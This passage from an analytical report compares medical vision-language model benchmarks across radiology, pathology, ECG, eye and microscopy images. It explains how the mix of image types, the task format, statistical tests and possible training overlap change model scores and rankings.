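On teaching cases, o3 scored more than twice as high as InternVL3-78B, a Chinese open-weight model, but on hospital cases the two were almost level. A buyer who saw only the teaching-case scores would have strongly preferred o3, although the hospital scores gave little reason to prefer any of the six models. Reasoning also helped less on hospital cases, where the reasoning model o3 beat GPT-4o by 0.02, compared with 0.33 on teaching cases.

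The models may have seen the Eurorad teaching cases during training, since the collection is public. The scores on rare diseases are consistent with this. Given only the patient history, nine of the ten models did better on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching cases, although rare diseases should be harder. In the hospital cases, seven of the ten did better on common diseases. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the hospital set has only 31 rare cases, and five models again did better on rare diseases once they had images. The researchers also point to differences in how complex and typical the cases were.

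Language was another possible cause of the poorer results on hospital cases, so the researchers had a model translate the Chinese histories into English and ran the test again. All ten models scored lower in English, and the drop was statistically significant for nine. Chinese text therefore does not seem to explain the poorer results. But machine translation can lose clinical detail, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of language.

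The last column is relevant to RadLE because RadLE uses single images. All six models scored lower with whole scans than with key images, even though the scans contain everything the key images show and much more. When the researchers supplied every frame, all eight models that could process so many did worse than with the key images, by 5% to 31%. The researchers conclude that the models struggle to find the slices that matter. The format may also explain some of the loss, since the scans were supplied as compressed video with one fixed brightness setting per series. Either way, a model's score on selected images probably overstates how well it can read a complete CT or MRI scan.

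RadM-Bench's results mostly concern CT and MRI. Only eight of its 720 cases contain only X-rays, and the researchers excluded cases that used only ultrasound or nuclear imaging.

### Scores differ by modality, and so does the order

*Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included more kinds of radiology image. It used 2,000 images from ROCOv2, a public collection of captioned radiology images: 746 CT images, 515 X-rays, 326 ultrasound images, 306 MRI images, 82 angiograms (images of blood vessels) and 25 others, mainly PET. The first four types make up 94.65% of the set. Two models, Seed1.5-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to identify the medical concepts in each image and write a caption.

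Scores were highest for X-ray, followed by ultrasound, then MRI and CT at about the same level, and were lowest for angiograms and the rare types. Hong and colleagues think the models had seen too few angiograms and rare images in training, but they could not check this because the developers do not document their training data. The overall average would barely reflect this weakness, since a model that scored zero on all of these images would still average about 95% of its score on the other images.

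The order of the modalities also differs from RadLE's, where four of the five models did best on MRI. The tasks differed, since a caption can earn credit for naming the body part and the type of scan, while RadLE required a hard diagnosis. The RadLE samples were small, and the caption scores came from another language model, whose ratings matched human ones 70% of the time. Still, the two benchmarks support opposite conclusions about whether AI reads MRI better than other scans.

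### What happens at another hospital

Specialised radiology software also needs to work on patients from other places. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for studies of diagnostic AI that reported results on both the developers' own data and outside data. Only six of 342 records met their criteria, and the most common reason for exclusion was a lack of external validation.

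| Scan and task | Developers' own data | Outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Chest CT: COVID-19, influenza or normal | AUC 0.91, sensitivity 87.9%, specificity 87.2% | AUC 0.90, sensitivity 83.4%, specificity 91.2% |
| Prostate MRI: cancer | AUC 0.95, sensitivity 96%, specificity 68% | AUC 0.91, sensitivity 95%, specificity 67% |
| Whole-body CT: cancer spread to bone | Accuracy 92.3% | Accuracy 91.1% |
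| Brain MRI: multiple sclerosis | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.93 |
| MRI: cancer (the review names both nasopharynx and prostate) | AUC 0.92, sensitivity 79.5%, specificity 91% | AUC 0.88, sensitivity 74.3%, specificity 92.8% |
| Neck CT: fractures | Sensitivity 85%, specificity 94% | Sensitivity 86%, specificity 70% |

The median fall in AUC was modest, at about 0.03. The abstract also reports larger losses in specificity, up to about 24 percentage points, which the paper's highlights shorten to "24%". Only the neck study showed a large loss. Of the other three studies that report specificity, two show a rise on outside data and one shows a fall of one percentage point.

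In the neck study, researchers tested a fracture detector from a Radiological Society of North America competition on older trauma patients. They chose 50 people with fractures and 50 without, instead of taking patients in the order they arrived, and Suleman and colleagues rate the resulting risk of bias as high. If the 70% specificity comes from the 50 people without fractures, 15 of them got false alarms, and the true specificity could plausibly lie between about 56% and 81%. Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in the spine or poorer scans may have made the software less accurate.

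The study is too small to show how much performance software generally loses at a new hospital, but a loss of this size would matter in use. If 5% of the patients scanned had a fracture, about 43% of the software's alarms would be correct with the original figures, but only 13% with the figures from the older patients, even though the software still found as many of the fractures.

Six studies is also a small sample, and a larger review that Suleman and colleagues cite is less reassuring. Of the 86 radiology algorithms it covered, 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. Changes in training can reduce the loss. In the multiple sclerosis study, the network reached an AUC of 0.836 on outside scans with ordinary training and 0.933 when the researchers added artificial lesions to the training images.

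### The claim a radiology benchmark supports

A well-made radiology benchmark supports claims about the modalities, tasks and case mix it tested. In August 2025, GPT-5 earned 30% of the available marks on the first RadLE, which used 50 deliberately hard single images from X-ray, CT and MRI without clinical history. Four radiologists earned 83%. A reasonable guess from these results is that GPT-5 is worse than radiologists at reading scans, but that claim goes beyond the test. Even a claim limited to these cases depends on the score reflecting image reading, and *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that some chest X-ray models can answer without the image.

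Hong and colleagues write that their conclusions may not fully apply to pathology slides or dermatology images, because all their data came from radiology. No simple correction to the scores would remove this limit. Even within radiology, moving from teaching cases to hospital cases in RadM-Bench cut o3's score by about 31% and raised InternVL3-78B's by about 56%. Readers therefore can't tell from a model's radiology score whether it would score higher or lower on tissue slides or skin photographs.

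## Multi-Med: one hallucination test on CT, MRI, chest X-ray, pathology and ECG

Here, hallucination means an answer that the image does not support. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it in much the same way and excludes findings that a model failed to mention, so a model that overlooks a tumour has made an error but has not hallucinated. *MedHEval* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition. It counts an answer as a hallucination caused by a gap in medical knowledge if the model correctly notices that part of a lung has filled with fluid but wrongly blames asthma.

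Most earlier hallucination tests, like the chest X-ray test by Gu and colleagues, used only radiology images. *HalluCXR* (May 2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays, and the most severe hallucinations occurred on the normal ones. That finding doesn't show whether models also invent disease on healthy tissue slides. Chang and colleagues added CT and MRI, and so did *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024), which introduced the Med-HallMark benchmark. It scores errors by severity, giving 0 for inventing disease on a normal image and 0.8 for naming the wrong type of scan, while a correct statement scores 1.

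Results on chest X-rays did not always hold for other radiology images. Chang and colleagues gave nine models 5,587 questions about chest X-rays and 3,610 about a mixture of X-ray, CT and MRI. CheXagent, a model trained only on chest X-rays, answered 73.9% of the chest X-ray questions correctly and 52.9% of the mixed ones. GPT-4o fell less, from 79.4% to 74.1%, so harder questions probably explain only part of CheXagent's drop.

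At least one early test, *Hallucination Benchmark in Medical Visual Question Answering* (Wu, Kim and Wu, 2024), included pathology questions as well as radiology ones. However, it reported accuracy by type of trick question and not by type of image, so its results can't show whether models did worse on pathology images. Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. Adding a sentence that told the model not to share false information if it didn't know the answer raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 24.4% to 55.4%.

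### The questions and the models

Cao and Peng built Multi-Med, described in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, to cover more kinds of image. Each of its 1,000 items pairs a question with a CT, an MRI, a chest X-ray, a pathology image or an electrocardiogram (ECG), and each type has 192 to 222 items. Vision-language models receive the ECGs as images, although an ECG is not a picture of the body.

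The test has four types of question, with 250 items each. The examples in the table come from Gu and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues, who used similar types.

| Question type | Example | What the model has to do | Mean accuracy of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A chest X-ray with the question "Where in the image is the lung opacity located?" | Read the image | 51.3% |
| Modality mismatch | A question about the main microscopic finding in a pathology image, shown with an unrelated picture | Notice that the question and the image don't belong together | 64.8% |
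| Incorrect premise | "Where in the image is the pleural effusion located?", with an X-ray that shows no fluid around the lungs | Notice that the question assumes something false | 45.9% |
| False suggestion | The lung opacity question again, with a wrong answer credited to a physician | Disagree with the physician | 15.8% |

Three-quarters of the items are therefore traps, and a model can avoid some of them without much skill at reading scans. GPT-4o got 99.2% of the mismatch questions right but only 64.0% of the baseline ones. False suggestions were the hardest type for nearly every model, and no model scored above 38.0% on them.

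The ten models are mostly old or small. GPT-4o, from 2024, is the only commercial one. The other general models are LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B), Qwen2-VL (2B and 7B) and Qwen3-VL (4B and 8B), with sizes in billions of parameters. The medically adapted models are LLaVA-Med-7B and MedGemma (4B and 27B). Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 72.9%, followed by GPT-4o with 70.2%.

LLaVA-Med came last with 7.5%, and it got none of the 250 incorrect-premise questions right. These scores may be a poor measure of how well it reads images, because a model that can't follow the answer format will score badly on any kind of image. When Wu and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA-Med on 1,000 multiple-choice questions where the right choice was "None of the above", its reply was not one of the listed options in 981 cases.

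Cao and Peng report no significant differences among the top four models, which range from Qwen3-VL-8B at 72.9% to MedGemma-27B at 57.1%. This result is mostly due to their statistical test. They divided the benchmark into 20 tasks (four question types on each of five image types), ranked the models on every task and compared the average ranks, which discards the size of each gap. With ten models and 20 tasks, two models' average ranks must differ by about three places for the difference to be significant. But Qwen3-VL-8B answered 158 more of the 1,000 questions correctly than MedGemma-27B. The 95% interval for that gap is about 12 to 20 percentage points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

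### Accuracy on each type of image

| Image type | Items | Mean of ten models | MedGemma-27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 222 | 45.8% | 64.0% | 70.7% |
| MRI | 195 | 48.3% | 62.1% | 74.9% |
| Chest X-ray | 192 | 45.2% | 60.9% | 73.4% |
| ECG | 197 | 42.6% | 49.7% | 62.4% |
| Pathology | 194 | 40.4% | 47.9% | 69.6% |

On average, the models did 5 to 8 points worse on pathology than on the radiology images. Cao and Peng conclude that current models generalise less well to ECGs and microscope images than to radiology.

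The comparison isn't quite fair, because the mix of question types differs between image types. False suggestions, the hardest type, make up 57 of the 194 pathology items but only 31 of the 197 ECG items, and ECG also has the most baseline questions. If image type made no difference and the models scored their usual average on each type of question, accuracy would be about 44% on the radiology images, 43% on pathology and 48% on ECG. The mix of questions therefore accounts for only about one percentage point of pathology's deficit. ECG should have been the easiest group but had the second-lowest score, so ECGs were probably harder for these models than the raw figures suggest, and perhaps harder than pathology.

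Cao and Peng also curated the images and questions from four existing collections, including PathVQA for pathology, so some of the gap between pathology and CT may reflect how different people wrote the original questions. The pathology images are individual pictures rather than whole slides, so even a high score wouldn't show that a model can search a slide for the important region.

### How the mix of images changes an average

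MedGemma-27B's accuracy depended on which images it was tested on. It answered 380 of the 609 radiology questions correctly (62.4%) and 93 of the 194 pathology questions (47.9%). The gap is 14.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 22. The different mix of question types in the two sets would explain only about 2 points of the gap.

Now suppose that someone builds a "medical image" benchmark from these questions and reports one average. The score depends on the share of each type of image:

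average = (radiology share × 62.4%) + (pathology share × 47.9%).

The average is 61.0% if 90% of the questions are about radiology and 55.2% if half are, even though the model and its answers are the same. In the first case, the benchmark would include too little pathology to affect the headline score much, so a pathologist who took the 61% as a guide to tissue images would overestimate the model's accuracy by about 13 points.

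The mix would hardly matter for GPT-4o, which would average 72.6% with the 90/10 mix and 71.2% with the even one. It scored 72.9% on radiology (95% interval 69.4% to 76.4%) and 69.6% on pathology (63.1% to 76.1%). The 95% interval for the 3.3-point difference runs from −4.1 to 10.7, so GPT-4o may be no worse on pathology.

GPT-4o scored 10.5 points lower on ECGs than on radiology, with an interval from about 3 to 18. A team that had added only pathology to its radiology test might have concluded that GPT-4o handles all medical images about equally well. The radiology–pathology gaps of GPT-4o and MedGemma-27B differ by 11 points, but that difference is uncertain, with an interval from about 0 to 22.

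The mix of image types could also change which of two models scores higher. LLaVA-1.5-13B beat the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B on radiology (46.0% against 39.6%) but scored slightly lower on pathology (39.7% against 40.7%).

This reversal could easily be due to chance. The smaller model got 79 of the 194 pathology questions right and the larger one got 77, a difference that luck could explain even if the models had done equally well on every other question. The larger model's lead on radiology is firmer, at 39 questions, though 28 of those are MRI questions. The results show that the larger model's advantage on radiology didn't clearly carry over to pathology, but not that the smaller model is better there.

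### Tests in which radiology is harder

Radiology images are not always easier for models than other medical images, though Multi-Med could give that impression. *KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested 51 models on 1,534 multiple-choice questions with 2,043 images from Korean medical licensing exams held between 2012 and 2023. Average accuracy was 59.0% on MRI, one of the highest figures for any type of image, but 51.5% on CT, one of the lowest. Only fetal heart rate traces were harder than CT, at 50.5%. The average was 58.5% for ECG, 57.7% for blood smears (blood cells under a microscope), 55.2% for X-ray and 52.9% for endoscopy.

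MRI's high average is weak evidence, because the exams contain only 40 MRI images. The published MRI scores differ in steps of about 3.7 points, which would fit 27 questions, so a single question can noticeably change a model's score. Choi and colleagues warn against drawing detailed conclusions about the smallest groups. The CT figure is more reliable, with 336 images.

MedGemma-27B took both tests, and its order of image types almost reversed.

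| MedGemma-27B | Multi-Med | KorMedMCQA-V |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 64.0% | 44.4% |
| MRI | 62.1% | 58.0% |
| X-ray | 60.9% (chest only) | 57.9% |
| ECG | 49.7% | 63.9% |
| Microscope images | 47.9% (pathology) | 62.8% (blood smears) |

CT was its best image type in Multi-Med and its second-worst in the Korean exam, ahead only of the fetal heart traces. The 19.5-point gap between ECG and CT in the exam is unlikely to be due to chance, given how many images of each there were. The microscope results are less comparable, because a blood smear shows separate cells and most pathology images show tissue.

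The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. Most Multi-Med questions are traps, while the exam questions describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step. One exam question describes a 67-year-old man with a sudden, severe headache, a stiff neck and vomiting, and asks the model to choose between five kinds of bleeding using a head CT. The symptoms alone favour one of the answers. A low exam score on CT may therefore be due to CT questions that involve harder diseases or whose text contains fewer clues, rather than to CT images being especially hard for models to read. The language of the exam might also matter, though it is the same for every type of image.

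The direction of the gap also varies between models given the same test. GPT-5 scored 89.1% on CT, below its overall 93.9%. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.9% on CT, slightly above its overall 96.9%, and its weakest results were on fetal heart traces and endoscopy. A gap in the average of 51 models, many of them small, can be absent from the model a hospital would consider.

The exam also helps to explain why general models beat medically adapted ones of the same size in Multi-Med, where Qwen3-VL-4B scored 64.2% and MedGemma-4B scored 27.0%. Cao and Peng suggest that medical training can weaken resistance to hallucination. But Google built MedGemma on a different general model, Gemma 3, which Multi-Med leaves out, so its results can't separate the effect of medical training from that of the underlying model. Choi and colleagues included Gemma 3 in their exam, where its 4B version scored 34.3%, MedGemma-4B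 scored 34.4%, and the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-4B scored 45.7%. On the exam, at least, MedGemma-4B's weakness came from the underlying model and not from its medical training.

In both of these tests, a model chooses an answer. *MieDB-100k* (Lai, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models that edit an image according to a written instruction. One task was to paint a named organ or area of disease in a given colour. Lai and colleagues compared the painted pixels with the expert outline using the Dice coefficient, on which 1 is a perfect match. Of the nine existing models they tested, GPT-Image-1 did best at this task, but it averaged only 0.467.

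The existing models did relatively well on endoscopy, dermoscopy and photographs of surgery, and much worse on CT, MRI and ultrasound. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the models' training on ordinary photographs, which look more like a picture of a mole than a slice through the abdomen. The scoring method can't have produced the pattern by favouring colour images, because when Lai and colleagues tested it on known outlines, it recovered them slightly less accurately on colour images (0.970) than on grey ones (0.999). The size of the target might also have contributed. A mole often fills much of a dermoscopy image, so a rough blob painted in the middle can score fairly well, while the same blob would miss a small tumour on CT.

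Lai and colleagues then trained one of the weaker models, OmniGen2, on their own collection of about 100,000 medical edits covering ten types of image. Its average Dice score on the painting task rose from 0.248 to 0.831, and its accuracy became much more even across image types. So its disadvantage on CT and MRI was not inherent to the images. Whether a model does better or worse on radiology than on other medical images depends on the task and the model, including its training data. A radiology score alone does not show which is the case.

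## MMBU: one benchmark across 35 kinds of biomedical image

Multi-Med's five image types leave out skin photographs, eye scans, endoscopy and much else. MMBU (Massive Multi-modal Biomedical Understanding) is far broader, with roughly 78,000 questions across 35 submodalities, including electron microscopy and other images that come mainly from research laboratories. D'Cunha and colleagues released it in June 2026 and later updated it.

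### How the team chose the images

The team decided what the benchmark should cover before looking for data. Two clinicians, two laboratory scientists and two bioinformaticians drew up a taxonomy, a structured list of specialties, image types and body parts, and revised it four times. The co-authors then proposed a total of 122 datasets for its entries. A software agent searched public repositories such as Kaggle and Zenodo for more datasets in categories that had too few, adding about 1,200 candidates. Five experts removed datasets with missing labels, damaged files or unclear licences, which left 440. The team kept 410 of these.

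Listing the image types before collecting data makes it easy to see which ones are missing. A benchmark built from whatever data is easy to find would probably contain mostly radiology, for the same reasons that radiology dominates the FDA's list. Starting with a list doesn't guarantee a similar number of images of each type, though. D'Cunha and colleagues plot the number of images per submodality on a logarithmic scale, which suggests that some have many times more than others.

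The team accepted only datasets with human-made labels and left out datasets that developers often use to train medical models. Nearly all the images are public, so a model may still have seen some of them in training.

Each item has up to 13 metadata fields, such as submodality, stain, specimen type, body region and the institution that made the image. Researchers can use them to compare, for example, slides with different stains or scans from different hospitals. Eight annotators curated and checked the items: a clinical pathologist, a surgeon and six biomedical engineers and informaticians with one to five years of experience. None has radiology, dermatology or ophthalmology as a main field. This matters more for the wording of the questions than for the answers, which come from the original datasets.

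### What older benchmarks cover

D'Cunha and colleagues compare MMBU with earlier collections of medical image questions.

| Benchmark | Submodalities | Questions | Where the images come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 1 | 6,000 | Pathology textbooks and an online image library |
| VQA-RAD | 3 | 3,000 | Radiology teaching cases |
| SLAKE | 3 | 2,000 | Three radiology datasets |
| MMMU (health and medicine part) | 6 | 2,000 | Exams, quizzes and textbooks |
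| OmniMedVQA | 12 | 128,000 | 73 classification datasets |
| GMAI-MMBench | 32 | 26,000 | 284 public and hospital datasets |
| MMBU | 35 | 78,000 | 410 datasets |

VQA-RAD and SLAKE both consist of X-ray, CT and MRI images. A developer who tests a model on these two and PathVQA, a common combination, has therefore covered only radiology and one kind of microscope image. OmniMedVQA has more questions than MMBU but about a third as many submodalities, so the number of questions doesn't show how many kinds of image a benchmark covers.

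MMBU covers 35 submodalities, slightly more than GMAI-MMBench's 32. D'Cunha and colleagues assigned the categories for GMAI-MMBench themselves, so the count of 32 depends on their judgement. MMBU differs more in its metadata, with 13 fields against 2, and in its coverage of research microscopy, which they say earlier benchmarks cover poorly. They call MMBU the largest benchmark of its kind, which is true of its range of datasets but not of its number of questions.

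### Tasks, answer formats and scoring

MMBU tests whether a model can see what is in an image, and leaves out clinical decisions such as the choice of treatment. It has four kinds of task:

- **Whole-image classification:** the model names what the image shows.
- **Classification of a boxed region:** the model names what is inside a box drawn on the image.
- **Classification of an outlined region:** the same, with an exact outline instead of a box.
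- **Object detection:** the model gets a name, such as a type of cell, and has to locate it with a box.

Each task has a closed format, where the model picks from a list of answers, and an open format, where it produces the answer itself, making eight tasks in all. For open detection, the model's box must have an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the correct box, meaning the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover.

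A rule-based program marks the closed answers and counts a reply as wrong if it can't find a valid choice in it. For open classification, a second language model judges whether the answer means the same as the reference, because a correct answer may use different medical terms. The judge has to check for differences in details such as the side of the body and the severity of the disease.

### Scores

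The main comparison covers 21 models and reports F1 scores, which here are close to the share of questions answered correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first on all eight tasks. It scored 0.478 on closed whole-image classification, where guessing would score 0.199, and 0.128 on the open version. Models may answer some closed questions correctly without using the image, since three of five models in a separate test scored slightly above chance without seeing it.

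Detection was the hardest task. Random guessing would score 0.172 on the closed version, and only Claude Opus 5 did better, with 0.203. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, scored 0.006. Poor vision alone can't explain a score that far below chance, so many of its replies were probably in a form that the marking program couldn't read.

A second evaluation gave eight models more help by including full metadata about each image in the prompts and asking for step-by-step reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the open-ended answers. The table shows mean accuracy across all eight tasks and lists two of them separately. The last column shows results from a third evaluation, the hard set, which has only open-ended questions. The team published 3,162 of these questions and kept 9,303 private.

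| Model | Mean of eight tasks | Whole image, closed | Whole image, open | Private hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.453 | 0.580 | 0.322 | 0.336 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.425 | 0.469 | 0.283 | 0.304 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.404 | 0.553 | 0.262 | 0.274 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.396 | 0.534 | 0.228 | 0.248 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.365 | 0.538 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.361 | 0.533 | 0.272 | 0.270 |
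| GPT-6 Luna | 0.343 | 0.480 | 0.201 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.272 | 0.468 | 0.169 | 0.174 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | – | – | 0.298 |

These scores date from 1 October 2026 and don't include Google's Gemini models, which did well on several radiology benchmarks.

Scores from different evaluations can't be compared. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.203 on closed detection in the main comparison and 0.488 in the second evaluation, which used different prompts, metadata and scoring. For the same reason, the gap between the second and last columns doesn't measure how much harder the hard set is.

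Claude Opus 5.5's lead doesn't depend on the judge, which matters because the judge was another Anthropic model and Anthropic also gave the team computing resources. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on all four closed tasks, which the fixed-rule program marks. On open detection it came second to GPT-6 Astra, scoring 0.243 against 0.296.

The gap between two models can also depend on whether the format is closed or open. Qwen3.8-27B matched GPT-6 Astra on closed whole-image classification (0.468 against 0.469) but scored far lower on the open version (0.169 against 0.283). A hospital that wants a model to choose from a fixed list of findings could reasonably draw a different conclusion from these results than one that wants it to describe an unfamiliar image.

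The tables include a score for guessing but none for humans, so the best model's mean of 0.453 can't be compared with a specialist's. Some questions may be difficult for anyone to answer from a single picture.

### Medically adapted models against their general versions

Unlike Multi-Med, MMBU pairs each adapted model with the general model it came from. The table gives F1 scores for the three closed classification tasks in the main comparison, with the general model first and the adapted model second.

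| General model → adapted model | Whole image | Outlined region | Boxed region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma 4B | 0.296 → 0.317 | 0.323 → 0.402 | 0.183 → 0.240 |
| Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.296 → 0.278 | 0.323 → 0.322 | 0.183 → 0.204 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → OctoMed-7B | 0.249 → 0.351 | 0.289 → 0.258 | 0.184 → 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Lingshu-7B | 0.249 → 0.150 | 0.289 → 0.170 | 0.184 → 0.104 |
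| Qwen2.5-VL-32B → Lingshu-32B | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.267 → 0.311 | 0.213 → 0.213 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B → LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.254 → 0.157 | 0.331 → 0.250 | 0.181 → 0.123 |
| *Guessing* | 0.199 | 0.183 | 0.162 |

Medical training had no consistent effect. OctoMed-7B and Lingshu-7B started from the same general model, but on whole images OctoMed-7B's score rose by 0.102 and Lingshu-7B's fell by 0.099. Lingshu-7B and LLaVA-Med both scored below the guessing score on whole images, so unreadable answers may again account for part of their loss. LLaVA-Med also gave unreadable answers in the multiple-choice test by Wu and colleagues.

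The gains were modest even for the models that improved. On most closed classification questions, the two versions were both right or both wrong. MedGemma 4B won on 18.7% of questions and lost on 13.4%, a net gain of about five points. OctoMed-7B's net gain was similar, and Lingshu-32B's was just over one point. Models with more medical training data tended to win more often, but D'Cunha and colleagues compared only a few pairs, which also differed in size, design and training method.

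The adapted models did best on near-infrared imaging, phase-contrast microscopy and specular microscopy, which photographs the cells on the inner surface of the cornea. None of these belongs to radiology, so a radiology-only evaluation could miss the images on which medical training helps most. However, some of these categories may be small, and the adapted models' average lead across all submodalities was only 0.08.

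Other tests also give mixed results. Google's developers report in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* that MedGemma beat Gemma 3 on tasks left out of its training, by 15.5% to 18.1% in classifying chest X-ray findings and by 2.6% to 10% in answering questions about medical images. Choi and colleagues found that MedGemma 1.5 4B scored 10.1 points more than Gemma 3 4B on the Korean licensing exam, but at 27 billion parameters MedGemma scored 56.8% and Gemma 57.3%. MedGemma 1.5 4B did no better than Gemma on MMBU's whole images. The exam tests medical knowledge and MMBU mostly tests perception, so the newer MedGemma may have gained medical knowledge without improving at perception.

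Comparisons between models from different families are harder to interpret. The best adapted model in the Korean exam, Lingshu-32B, was 17.6 points behind the best open-weight general model, Qwen3-VL-32B in its reasoning mode. But Lingshu-32B comes from the previous generation of Qwen, so the gap also reflects Qwen3-VL's newer generation and its use of reasoning. A similar problem affects *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, where MedGemma did worse than the unrelated Qwen3-VL on all five image types.

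Adapted models may have an advantage that accuracy on clean images doesn't show. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) reports how much accuracy five models lost when researchers degraded medical images, for example with noise or heavy compression. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points. MedGemma, a medical model, lost 3.1 points. GPT-4o mini, a general model, lost fewer than 8, so stability isn't unique to medical models. MedGemma was much less stable when it had to mark where something was in an image. After extra training for that task, its score still fell from 65.4% to 22.3% on degraded images.

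### Gains that did not carry over

D'Cunha and colleagues also tested the adapted models on three older benchmarks, PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, and compared the results with the matching parts of MMBU. All of the adapted models beat their general versions on the older benchmarks. On MMBU's radiology and pathology images, OctoMed also beat its general version, MedGemma scored about the same as its general version, and the Lingshu models scored lower than theirs.

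This is a problem even for claims about radiology alone. A developer who trained a model on medical data and saw its VQA-RAD and SLAKE scores rise could conclude that it now reads radiology images better. The Lingshu models would have fitted that description, but they did worse than their general versions on a broader set of radiology and pathology images.

One possible cause is that developers often train medical models on the training portions of these same benchmarks. This is legitimate because the test questions are still new to the model, but the images come from the same sources, and the same people wrote the questions in the same style. A rise in the score may therefore show that the model has learned the style of SLAKE's questions about scans, much as software can learn the practices of one hospital.

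*Aloe-Vision* (2026), which presents medically adapted models trained without any SLAKE examples, offers some support for this explanation. Lingshu and another medical model, Hulu-Med, beat the other models on SLAKE by about 15% to 20%, a much clearer lead than on the other benchmarks. Training overlap would produce this pattern, but Lingshu could just be better at SLAKE's kind of question.

D'Cunha and colleagues say that their comparison does not separate overlap from other differences between the benchmarks. The wording of the questions is one such difference. When they wrote new questions for the same GMAI-MMBench images, the models' scores changed by amounts that varied between models. MMBU's questions also avoid disease names and any hint of cancer, which removes clues that a medically trained model might have learned to use.

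Overlap also can't easily explain why Lingshu got worse. If a model had only learned the style of the older benchmarks, its MMBU score should have stayed level. A fall suggests that the medical training damaged an ability the general model had, perhaps following an unfamiliar answer format. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same general model, one with the training portions of the benchmarks and one without, and run both on the old and new tests. If only the first copy improved on the old tests, overlap would be the likely cause.

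### Differences between submodalities

MMBU covers 35 submodalities, so it can show differences that broader categories hide. Scores were generally lower on electron microscopy than on MRI or light microscopy. They were also lower on OCT angiography, which maps the small blood vessels of the retina, than on near-infrared images. Within microscopy, the ranking of the model families changed from one submodality to the next.

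D'Cunha and colleagues warn against attributing the low scores to a lack of training data, even though public collections contain far more MRI scans than electron micrographs. Their results don't measure how much of each image type a model saw in training, and the submodalities differ in the number of test images and the difficulty of the questions. A low score on a small category could also be partly due to chance. They recommend reporting results separately for each modality, which doesn't require knowing why the scores differ.

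A single score on OmniMedVQA can hide a lot. In *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on figures from biomedical papers to make M³LLM. They tested it on 86,938 questions from the public part of OmniMedVQA, after removing four COVID-19 datasets whose images might have come from papers.

| Image type | M³LLM's accuracy | Position among the models tested |
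|---|---|---|
| MRI | 93.1% | First |
| OCT | 91.6% | First |
| Retinal photographs | 88.8% | 0.1 points behind the best |
| X-ray | 88.3% | First |
| Ultrasound | 87.6% | First |
| CT | 87.2% | First |
| Microscopy | 81.8% | 0.9 points behind the best |
| Dermoscopy | 76.1% | 7.1 points behind the best |

M³LLM came first on all four types of radiology image, with an average accuracy of about 89%. A dermatologist who relied on a radiology-only evaluation would have chosen the wrong model, since another model did clearly better on dermoscopy, where M³LLM's accuracy was 13 points below its radiology average. The radiology results were a good guide for the two kinds of eye image, where M³LLM scored about as well as it did on radiology. The gap between MRI and dermoscopy may partly reflect easier MRI questions, since the questions for each type come from different datasets.

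M³LLM's overall accuracy was 88.6%, but it would be 86.8% if each image type counted equally, so the image types on which it did well must have more of the questions. Its lead over Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 77.0% on the same questions, shows that medical training can produce large gains on a benchmark outside that training.

### Five kinds of eye image

Model rankings can also change within one specialty. Qin and colleagues tested 24 models, all now fairly old, on LMOD+, the benchmark of eye images. In one task, the models had to name the part of the eye or the surgical instrument in each box drawn on an image. The table gives F1 scores for four of the models.

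| Image type | Images | GPT-4o | InternVL-1.5-4B | InternVL-2.0-8B | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes from surgery | 2,256 | 0.286 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| OCT | 3,859 | 0.851 | 0.555 | 0.137 | 0.036 |
| Scanning laser images | 10,000 | 0.621 | 0.723 | 0.334 | 0 |
| Lens photographs | 2,432 | 0.409 | 0.423 | 0.518 | 0.133 |
| Colour retinal photographs | 3,386 | 0.445 | 0.600 | 0.506 | 0.344 |
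| All images | 21,933 | 0.576 | 0.572 | 0.317 | 0.079 |

GPT-4o and InternVL-1.5-4B, a small open-weight model, scored almost the same overall, but GPT-4o led by 0.30 on OCT and trailed by 0.16 on colour retinal photographs. InternVL-2.0-8B scored far lower overall but beat both on lens photographs. For this task, a clinic that mostly takes retinal photographs would do better with InternVL-1.5-4B than with GPT-4o, while one that mostly uses OCT would do much better with GPT-4o.

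The near-tie also depends on the mix of images. Scanning laser images, on which InternVL-1.5-4B did best, make up 46% of the total. If the five types counted equally, GPT-4o would lead 0.522 to 0.470.

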